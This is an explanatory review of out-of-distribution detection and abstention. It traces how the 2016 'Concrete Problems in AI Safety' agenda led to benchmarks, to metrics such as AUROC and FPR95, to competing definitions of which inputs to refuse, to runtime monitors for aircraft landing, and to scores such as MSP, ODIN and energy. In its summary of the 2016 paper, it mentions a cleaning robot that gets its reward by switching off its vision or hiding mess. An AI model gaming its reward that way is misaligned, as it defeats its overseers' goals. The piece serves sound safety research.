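# Declining to predict on unfamiliar inputs: the "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" agenda and the benchmarks that followed

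## What the 2016 paper asked models to do

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, called its training data, and then applies what it has learned to new inputs. Researchers call an input in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it doesn't. For example, a photograph of an airplane is unfamiliar to a program that learned only to tell cats from dogs. The program has no label for airplanes, so it will output "cat" or "dog", often with high confidence, and nobody reading the output could tell that something had gone wrong. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have done a good deal of work on models that detect such inputs and then withhold the answer, act cautiously or pass the case to a person.

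The usual starting point within AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of real AI systems. This definition excludes deliberate misuse and hostile attacks, which the paper lists as neighbouring fields. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) explained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and that he and his co-authors wanted to tie it to actual machine learning research. He called the problems minor at the time but important for future systems.

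There are five of them, and an imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates each.

- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if its reward is for seeing no mess, it should not switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should learn to throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones even though people can check its choices only now and then.
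- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: it should recognise when its surroundings differ from those it trained in, and behave sensibly there.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight deals with a right objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right and can be evaluated often enough, but the system causes harm by acting on too little data, badly chosen data or a model too simple for its task.

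The last two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, can be seen as a pair because perfect knowledge would fix both. A robot that understood electricity would keep the mop away from the outlet, because its objective already counts a short circuit as a bad result. Similarly, a robot that knew how offices differ from factories would not use factory methods in an office. But a robot rewarded for an office without visible mess would still hide the mess, and greater knowledge would help it do so. In safe exploration, the agent collects the missing data by trial and can cause harm while doing so; the paper reviews remedies such as practising in simulation. In distributional shift, the agent has finished collecting data and meets conditions that differ from those it learned from. The paper's abstract files both under harm during the learning process, which is a slightly awkward label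 for distributional shift, since its damage usually comes after training, when the model is in use.

### The argument about distributional shift

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" begins with the mistakes people make when they fly an airplane or look after a child for the first time. The valuable skill, which it calls rare, is to recognise one's own ignorance instead of trusting habits formed in other situations. Machine learning systems mostly lack this skill. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions.

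Engineers can plan for poor performance if they can see it, but high confidence hides a model's mistakes from the safeguards that would have caught them. In the paper's medical example, a hospital might send a doctor every scan on which the software is unsure, but the doctor would not be sent a scan that the software had misdiagnosed with high confidence. In the power-grid example, no one reviews the agent's decisions. The agent wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of electricity, sends more, and overloads the grid. The cleaning robot uses harsh factory chemicals in an office, or tries to wash a pet with soap the first time it encounters one. A safety check that relies on a vision system to determine whether the route is clear will also miss any obstacle the vision system misses.

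This is called silent failure. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for it within the year. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) gives the everyday example of an English phone assistant. If you speak to it in another language, it produces an English sentence that usually has nothing to do with what you said, with no sign of an error.

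Most of the cases in the 2016 paper are scenarios rather than measurements. The exception is the speech example, which is based on what some of the authors had seen while training their own speech recognisers. This is weak evidence for a general claim about machine learning, but later experiments on images and text supported the claim.

The formal version is short. A model trains on data from one distribution, p0, and then goes to work on a possibly different one, p*. There are plenty of labelled examples from p0 and few or none from p*, so nobody can simply mark the model's answers in use and see how it is doing. The goal is that the model "performs reasonably" on p*, and Amodei and colleagues spell this out in two parts:

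1. "it often performs well on p*";
2. "it knows when it is performing badly".

A parenthesis adds that the model would ideally avoid or soften the bad performance by "taking conservative actions or soliciting human input".

Without the first part, a model could avoid failing silently by declaring itself incompetent on every input, which would make it useless. The second part matters when p* looks nothing like p0. Accurate prediction may then be impossible, but a model can still meet the second part by reporting that its error is large. "Knows" here means only that some output of the model, such as its confidence, goes down where its errors go up.

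The wording leaves open whether the model should know this about each input or about p* as a whole. The doctor needs a warning on the particular scan, while an engineer deciding whether to install the software at a new hospital needs an error rate for that hospital's patients. The paper calls for both a way to detect failures and statistical assurances about how often they will occur. It also reviews ways to estimate error without labels, including importance weighting and unsupervised risk estimation, all of which rest on assumptions. Most later work on detection tried to identify failures on individual inputs.

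### The speech experiment

As a demonstration project, the paper also proposes training a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on others, such as noisy and accented speech. The system need not transcribe this unfamiliar speech well, but its confidence must be well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the words to which it gives 80% confidence should be right. It must also remain as accurate on the original dataset.

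"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a single method that could do this consistently for speech, images and the sentiment of texts would inspire confidence in how it handles novel inputs generally. The paper also suggests a harder version, in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and decide what to do about its own transcription errors.

By 2025, the first half of the experiment looked partly done. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 400 sentences, each at 29 levels of added noise. Transcription got rapidly worse once the noise was louder than the speech (below 0 decibels, in their measure). Calibration held up until about −5 to −10 decibels, although nobody had trained the model for it. Between those points, Whisper makes many mistakes,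 but its confidence falls roughly in line with its accuracy, which was the 2016 paper's goal.

It breaks down beyond that band. Under the heaviest noise, between −18 and −5 decibels, about 11% of all tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. The true share may be higher, because the researchers first removed transcripts that looked like obvious inventions, and confident invention is a clear case of silent failure. To reduce these errors, they added a small network that predicts which tokens are overconfident and lowers the confidence of only those tokens. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 58%, and the share of confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6%.

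The add-on does not meet the 2016 proposal as written, which called for good calibration on conditions absent from training. It was trained on speech mixed with the same kind of artificial noise, at the same range of volumes, as the speech it was tested on. Whisper was trained on a very large collection of recordings, which probably already included moderate noise. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It retrained Whisper to take a recording with a proposed transcript and give a confidence for each word. The smallest version roughly matched a strong existing method on speech like its training data and beat it on eight datasets from elsewhere. The large version beat it by a wide margin on all the datasets. These confidence estimates are better on unfamiliar speech, but that is still some way from a guarantee that they are right.

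### How "knowing" became "refusing"

In its section on distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses recognising poor performance, acting conservatively and using human input. The section does not ask a model to refuse to predict. The closest it comes is a remark that being able to tell when inputs are "too novel to admit good predictions" is probably important.

Later authors describe the desired behaviour as refusing to predict. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write that a trustworthy vision system should detect unknown examples and reject them or hand them to people, and that on a class outside its labels the model "should not make any prediction". In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) want the model to "abstain from predicting" on an unseen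 class. Shafaei and his co-authors define a reject function that gives each input a 0 or a 1, and the rest of the system uses the model's prediction only if the function accepts the input. The general term for withholding a definite prediction or answer is abstention.

The new wording is easier to test but narrower. Withholding a label is a natural form of caution for a classifier, which only outputs labels, but less natural for a system in the middle of a task. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes this point in its discussion of side effects, where it notes that suddenly stopping may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

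The detection target also changed, from inputs on which the model would perform badly to, for the most part, inputs that are new. The survey distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, inputs come from classes the model has no label for, like the airplane. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as with a blurred photograph of a dog. Yang and colleagues put the focus of OOD detection on semantic shift, and note that researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model still performs well. The noisy speech in the 2016 experiment is a covariate shift, because noise does not change what the speaker said. By the later standard, the system should transcribe it correctly, so the paper's own demonstration project falls largely outside the task that developed from its aim.

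OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), published the same day as the paper, already suggested the later task. It explained distributional shift with the example of image classifiers that show appropriate uncertainty on new kinds of images. Researchers probably took this direction because public image datasets are plentiful and anyone can test a classifier built for one dataset on images from another.

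### Logits, scores and thresholds

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_i is the logit for class i, K is the number of classes, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives the airplane and produces a logit of 2 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax then gives cat a probability of 73%. If the cat logit were 4, the probability would be 95%. The exponential grows fast, so a modest rise in one logit changes the probabilities a lot. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as the main reason for the high confidence of softmax classifiers.

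Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, which matters for unfamiliar inputs. Logits of 4 and 1 give a 95% probability of cat, and so do logits of −4 and −7, which indicate weak support for both classes. The probabilities of cat and dog must add up to one whatever the picture shows, leaving none for "neither". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

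A model's top probability can be useful for comparing inputs even when it is misleading as a probability. If it is usually lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, a system can use it to tell them apart, even if both values are high, such as 91% and 99%. Used this way, the top probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It is the simplest example of a detection score, a number the system computes for each input to decide whether to abstain.

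*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such detectors, gives their general form. A function S(x) gives the input x a higher score the more unfamiliar x seems. The detector flags x as unfamiliar when S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, and otherwise lets the classifier's prediction stand. MSP fits this form if S(x) is one minus the top probability, which requires no change to the classifier.

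Such a detector can wrongly refuse a familiar input or accept an unfamiliar one, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A cautious threshold sends people many cases the model would have handled well, and loosening it makes the model label more airplanes as cats. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does.

For example, suppose a classifier's confidence, measured by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on four familiar inputs, and 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 on four unfamiliar ones. The system declines to predict on any input whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

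| Refuse below | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Familiar inputs wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.98 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

No threshold gets all eight right, because one unfamiliar input has a higher confidence than three of the familiar ones.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on the choice of a single threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly refused as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

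The four familiar and four unfamiliar inputs can be matched into 16 pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The detector ranks a pair correctly when the familiar input has the higher confidence. The familiar input at 0.99 ranks above all four unfamiliar ones. Those at 0.95 and 0.90 each rank above three, all except the one at 0.97, and the one at 0.60 ranks above two. The detector therefore ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 75%.

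AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every confidence in the example leaves the AUROC at 75%, though the confidences now mean something quite different. Conversely, the add-on that Huo and colleagues built for Whisper greatly improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence separated right tokens from wrong ones. The error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. The goal in the 2016 speech experiment was calibration, and the later benchmarks mostly report AUROC, so a high score on the benchmarks does not show that a model has met that goal.

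AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Thulasidasan and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for comparing methods, but it can hide from someone running a system how many refusals are mistakes. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly refusing 20% of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and refuses 19,980 familiar ones, so more than 99% of its refusals are mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on how common each kind of input is.

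The other standard figure, FPR95 (false positive rate, where "positive" means "unfamiliar"), is the share of familiar inputs wrongly refused when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Lower is better. In the example, catching at least 95% of four unfamiliar inputs means catching all four. The threshold then has to be above 0.97, which refuses three of the four familiar inputs, so the FPR95 is 75%. It equals the AUROC here only by coincidence. Most of this error comes from a single airplane that received high confidence. FPR95 is sensitive to the few hardest unfamiliar inputs, whose effect can be hidden in an average over all pairs.

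Some papers swap the roles and treat familiar inputs as the positives. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the false positive rate is therefore the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones. On the same eight inputs, accepting all four familiar ones means accepting every input that scores 0.60 or higher. That includes two of the four unfamiliar inputs, so the rate is 50% instead of 75%. The AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score changes sign along with the labels. *OpenOOD* (2022) counted familiar inputs as positive, but its successor, v1.5, counts the unfamiliar ones. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same convention.

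## Deciding which inputs the model should refuse

To compute an AUROC, researchers and engineers must first mark each test input as one the system should accept or refuse. They use four main definitions of what to refuse, and these give different labels to ordinary inputs such as a blurred photograph. A detector that is perfect by one definition can make serious mistakes by another.

### Four definitions

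Engineers start from the conditions in which they have approved a system to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from self-driving car safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea to machine learning components in aviation. Its examples of conditions to specify include the weather and the brightness and blur of a camera image. An input is outside the ODD if it breaks any of the written conditions, regardless of the model's training data.

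Machine learning researchers usually start from the training data instead and say the system should refuse any out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A narrower version counts only semantic shift, so the system should refuse airplanes but still classify blurred dogs. Under the remaining definition, an input is out-of-model-scope if the model's prediction on it is wrong, regardless of where the input came from.

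Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate some of the differences with a car designed to read European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it because few training images show it. Even with adequate data, the model can fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. Hodge et al. use "OOD" broadly enough to cover all three cases, while most researchers would call the last sign a familiar input that the model gets wrong. The remedies also differ, and are respectively to keep the car in Europe, collect more photographs, and retrain the model.

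Suppose the cat-dog classifier was trained only on sharp photographs, and its engineers approved it for photographs of cats and dogs with no more than slight blur. The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each definition.

| Input and the classifier's label | Outside the ODD | OOD | Semantic shift only | Out-of-model-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, labelled "dog" | accept | accept | accept | accept |
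| Slightly blurred dog, labelled "dog" | accept | refuse | accept | accept |
| Heavily blurred dog, labelled "cat" | refuse | refuse | accept | refuse |
| Clear cat, labelled "dog" | accept | accept | accept | refuse |
| Airplane, labelled "cat" | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The definitions agree only on the clear dog and the airplane. A perfect detector of semantic shift would score an AUROC of 100% on that task but let through two of the three wrong labels. A perfect OOD detector would let through one wrong label, on the clear cat, and reject a correct one, on the slightly blurred dog. Following the last column would avoid both kinds of error, but filling it in requires knowing the correct labels.

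### The formal definition in OpenOOD v1.5

When Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, they found that earlier papers, including theoretical ones, had never formally defined OOD data. They proposed a definition that compares two distributions over inputs x and correct labels y. One is the familiar distribution, with density p_ID, and the other has density p_OOD. The second is out-of-distribution with respect to the first if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region R such that

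∬_R p_OOD(x, y) dx dy > δ, and

∬_R p_ID(x, y) dx dy < ε for every ε > 0.

Each double integral is the probability that an example from that distribution falls in R. A probability smaller than every positive number is zero. So even if δ is 0.999, some region contains more than 99.9% of the unfamiliar distribution and none of the familiar one, which means the two do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car picture labeled "car", which has zero probability in a dataset of animals. They also apply the definition to a model that rates how positive a film review is, for which a sentence unrelated to films would be OOD.

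This definition applies to whole distributions, not to single inputs. Suppose that 90% of the photographs reaching the cat-dog classifier are airplanes and 10% are cats and dogs from the familiar distribution. Any region that contains more than 95% of this mixture must include more than half of the cat and dog photographs, so its probability under the familiar distribution is well above zero. The mixture is therefore not OOD, even though the system should refuse 90% of its photographs. To use the definition on one photograph, someone must first decide which distribution it came from. Benchmark designers do this by taking familiar and unfamiliar images from different datasets.

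The definition is also broader than the test that Zhang and colleagues built on it. If no training photograph was blurred, a set of blurred dog photographs does not overlap with the training distribution, so it counts as OOD under the definition. But their benchmark tests for semantic shift in practice, since it treats a blurred dog photograph as in-distribution because "dog" is one of the classifier's labels.

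They then define the detector's goal as keeping down the share of accepted inputs that are unfamiliar. This formula doesn't include the classifier's predictions, so accepting a clear picture of a cat counts as correct even if the classifier calls it a dog. Zhang and colleagues note that the classifier's own task should count too, but they leave it out of the detection score.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

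Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object to deciding which inputs to refuse without considering the model's errors. They study runtime monitors, which check a model while it is in use and discard predictions that seem unsafe. They argue that a monitor is meant to stop wrong predictions, and that OOD detection is a proxy for this. The proxy assumes that a network predicts correctly on data like its training data and incorrectly on everything else.

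Their alternative starts from the model's scope, the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The model's scope, D_f, is the set of inputs x for which its prediction f(x) matches the correct answer Ω(x). A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and refuses all others. Two networks trained on the same data will usually make different mistakes, so they have different scopes and need different monitors. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), by contrast, depends only on the task and the training data.

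Guérin and colleagues also argue that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. They took a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made the test images brighter and brighter. Accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and finally 38%. It is unclear which of these steps makes the images unfamiliar. If the line comes before the 80% step, the monitor should refuse images that the network usually classifies correctly. Drawing the line where accuracy falls below a chosen level would not determine whether to refuse any single image, because accuracy is measured over a set of images.

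To measure how much the choice matters, they paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones. The familiar datasets were CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Of the nine unfamiliar datasets, three contained new classes, three contained familiar images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. Testing two networks on each pairing made 54 scenarios.

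They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. New classes should be its best case, because a network is always wrong about a class it has no label for. Even there, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The errors it missed were on familiar images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts. On altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and refused many correct predictions.

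The 93% probably makes OOD detection look more useful than it is, because unfamiliar images are far more common in such tests than in most real uses. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and 1% of inputs are of a new class, then out of 10,000 inputs it gets all 100 unfamiliar ones wrong, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of these 595 errors, or 17%.

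Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors, including the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were meant to catch OOD images or the network's errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which refuses an image if the network's internal values fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. Someone choosing a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. Monitors usually learn what "normal" looks like from all the training images, including those that the network misclassifies. Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving these out, which raised the average share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its refusals that were justified.

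The error-based target has a precedent from 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on misclassified images as well as unfamiliar ones, but as two separate problems. This target is also closer than OOD detection to the goal of Amodei and colleagues, a model that can detect when it is performing badly.

### Reasons to refuse unfamiliar inputs anyway

One practical argument for OOD detection is that errors are hard to collect. To train a monitor on a network's mistakes, a developer needs labelled examples of them, and a well-trained network makes few. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. To find more mistakes, the developer has to gather new images and pay people to label them. For an OOD test, the developer only needs to know that the images came from a different source than the training data. Guérin and colleagues reply that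 public datasets already have labels, so researchers can easily check which predictions were wrong. That is a good reason to score monitors on errors in research, but it does not help a hospital whose new scans have no labels yet.

Another argument is that a correct prediction on an unfamiliar input may be luck. A cat-dog classifier will get about half of its photographs right by guessing, even if they are too blurred to recognise. Under an error-based target, the monitor should accept that half and refuse the other, although nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. Zhang and colleagues take the stricter view that a model cannot make a prediction for inputs with practically no probability under its training distribution. This seems right when the model is only guessing, but less so when its accuracy stays well above chance. The network classified 38% of the brightest CIFAR-10 images correctly,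 whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

Safety engineers have a further reason to be strict, because they make their case for a system by testing it under stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that the system's safety guarantees cannot be assumed to hold outside its operational design domain (ODD). Even if the model makes a correct prediction outside that domain, no tested error rate suggests that the next one will be correct too. A monitor that learned to recognise errors from familiar data has the same problem, because it may fail in the same conditions as the model.

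### Monitors for landing an aircraft

In vision-based landing, a camera photographs the runway during the approach, and software works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the picture. Errors can be catastrophic. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA wants developers to write requirements for monitoring the operational design domain (ODD), monitoring performance and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The system should also check that its outputs and its confidence stay within specified limits. It has no correct answer to compare against during a landing, so these last checks are the nearest substitute for detecting errors directly.

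This guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that the 2024 framework gives developers only limited help in defining an ODD in practice.

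Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on the task of finding the runway in an image. The difficulty with ODDs appeared immediately. They defined approved positions and angles for the approach, and only 64% of the training images in a dataset made for this very task met them. They discarded the others, trained a small detection network on 6,410 synthetic images, and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. Each monitor looked at something different:

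- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the approved ranges, without looking at the image.
- The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and refused it if any value was extreme for the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor looked at the network's last-layer values and refused the image if they were unlike those of correct detections in training.

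In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all test images. The last column, which can be calculated from them, is the error rate on the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors in use | Wrong but accepted | Right but refused | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
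| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors roughly halve the number of wrong predictions that get through, mostly by refusing about 41% of all images. The predictions they accept are only slightly more reliable than before. Refusing images at random would leave the error rate among accepted predictions at 20.2%, and the ODD and OOD monitors alone barely improve on that. The out-of-model-scope monitor is more selective, since the model was wrong on about 38% of the images it refused, against 21% for the OOD monitor. Combined, the monitors catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. Dario and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitors are complementary, but monitors that refused images at random would also come close to that sum. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors refuse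 too many good predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

The ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with brightness, blur, fog or noise. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor refused every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught very few of the errors and let through wrong predictions on 76.9% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that the out-of-model-scope monitor depends on the network's internal workings, which the damage also disturbs. They recommend filtering out plainly unfamiliar images first and using this monitor on the rest.

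Such caution loses few correct predictions when the network is nearly always wrong, but many otherwise. In the thickest fog, the network was right on 71% of images, while the OOD monitor refused 95% of them. Dario and colleagues accept this loss because such conditions are rare. The monitor also misses damage that hardly affects its four measurements. Under one moderate form of blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

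Fog also shows that the boundary between these definitions depends on the available instruments. The approved conditions required clear weather, so a foggy approach was outside the ODD. But the dataset had no information on weather or lighting, so the ODD monitor could not detect fog, and the OOD monitor had to do it instead.

Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use "out-of-model-scope" in another sense. They consider an input out of scope if the network's internal features lack the runway structure that its predictions rely on, whether or not the prediction is wrong. They argue that European guidance calls for monitoring a system's "situation representation", which they take to include a network's internal features. EASA defines the term more broadly, as information about the environment,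 the system and its user.

Their network estimates the positions of the runway's corners in an image. They broke its internal activity into 512 recurring patterns, many of which respond to recognisable things such as runway edges and markings. A simple classifier used 34 of these patterns to tell whether a runway was in view, with an AUROC of 96%. An engineer can inspect the patterns to see which were missing when the monitor refused an image, which is harder with a single unfamiliarity score.

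The test was fairly easy, however. Valentin and colleagues compared image crops that contained the whole runway with crops that left out all four of its corners. The second kind has no correct answer, like the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier. The experiment did not measure whether the monitor catches bad estimates when the runway is in view, which are a real danger. On half of the test images, the network's average error was above 1.9 pixels, and an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

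## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A system needs a detection score whatever kind of input it is meant to refuse. Most scores are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier and leave it unchanged. They differ in which part of the classifier's computation they use. A neural network first turns an image into features, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and its last layer computes the logits from them. Some scores use only the logits, some compare the features with stored features from the training images, and others need additional models.

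| Score | Sign of an unfamiliar input | Needed besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | Low top probability | Nothing |
| ODIN | Low top probability after adjusting the softmax and the image | A gradient, a second run of the network and two tuned settings |
| Maximum logit | Low top logit | Nothing |
| Energy | High energy, computed from all the logits | Nothing |
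| Mahalanobis distance | Features far from every class average | Class averages and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | Features far from those of training images | The features of every training image |
| Deep ensemble | An unsure average prediction | Several trained networks |
| Generative likelihood | Low probability density | A separate generative model |

The papers that proposed these scores mostly report a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. This is FPR95 with the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images swapped.

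### Scores from the logits

MSP takes no extra computation and often detects unfamiliar inputs better than a classifier's high confidence on them would suggest. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for telling random noise from digits, even though the digit classifier was 91% confident on that noise.

But MSP ignores the overall size of the logits, as the cat-dog example showed. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces these logits for two images:

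| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1) | 0.976 | 6 | −6.02 |
| (2, −2, −3) | 0.976 | 2 | −2.02 |

The second set of logits is the first with 4 subtracted from each, so MSP gives both images the same score, while the maximum logit and the energy differ between them.

ODIN, the method in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, still uses the top probability but changes the calculation in two ways. It first divides every logit by a number T, the temperature:

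probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Ordinary softmax uses a temperature of T = 1, while ODIN often uses T = 1,000. The higher temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, but the small differences that remain can rank images better. The top probability then depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on how close the second-highest logit is.

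For example, a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks might give a dog the logits (5, 4, −6), since dogs look a bit like cats and nothing like trucks, and an unfamiliar picture the logits (5, 1, 1). MSP is 0.73 for the dog and 0.96 for the unfamiliar picture, so it wrongly ranks the dog as less familiar. At T = 1,000, the values are 0.33467 and 0.33422, so the dog now ranks as more familiar. But MSP is the same for (6, 2, 1) and (2, −2, −3) at every temperature, because the gaps between their logits are the same.

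ODIN's other change is to the image. It shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

Here the gradient ∇ log S measures how sensitive the log of the top probability is to each pixel value. The shift raises that log by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. In the experiments, this sum tended to be larger for familiar images, so the same small shift raised their scores more.

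With both changes, the miss rate of one network trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% on images cropped from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet. On a second network, it fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN helped little when the unfamiliar images were close to the familiar ones. When 80 of CIFAR-100's classes were treated as familiar and the other 20 as unfamiliar, the miss rate fell from 84.1% to 81.1%.

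These results also relied on tuning with unfamiliar images, which an engineer may not have. The researchers held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to choose T and ε, so each dataset got its own ε, as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out. The original paper found that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but tuning still required some unfamiliar images.

The maximum logit needs no tuning. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. A classifier that knows many dog breeds may divide its probability among several of them when shown an ordinary dog. MSP is then low because the breed is hard to determine, even though the picture is familiar. The maximum logit stays high because logits, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up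 to a fixed total.

Switching from MSP to the maximum logit made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the classes are fairly distinct. The average AUROC was 90.08% with MSP and 90.22% with the maximum logit. On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. It rose only from 61% to 64% on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the most realistic of the five tests.

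Energy combines all the logits into one number:

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax formula. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the score and showed how it relates to MSP:

log MSP = maximum logit + E

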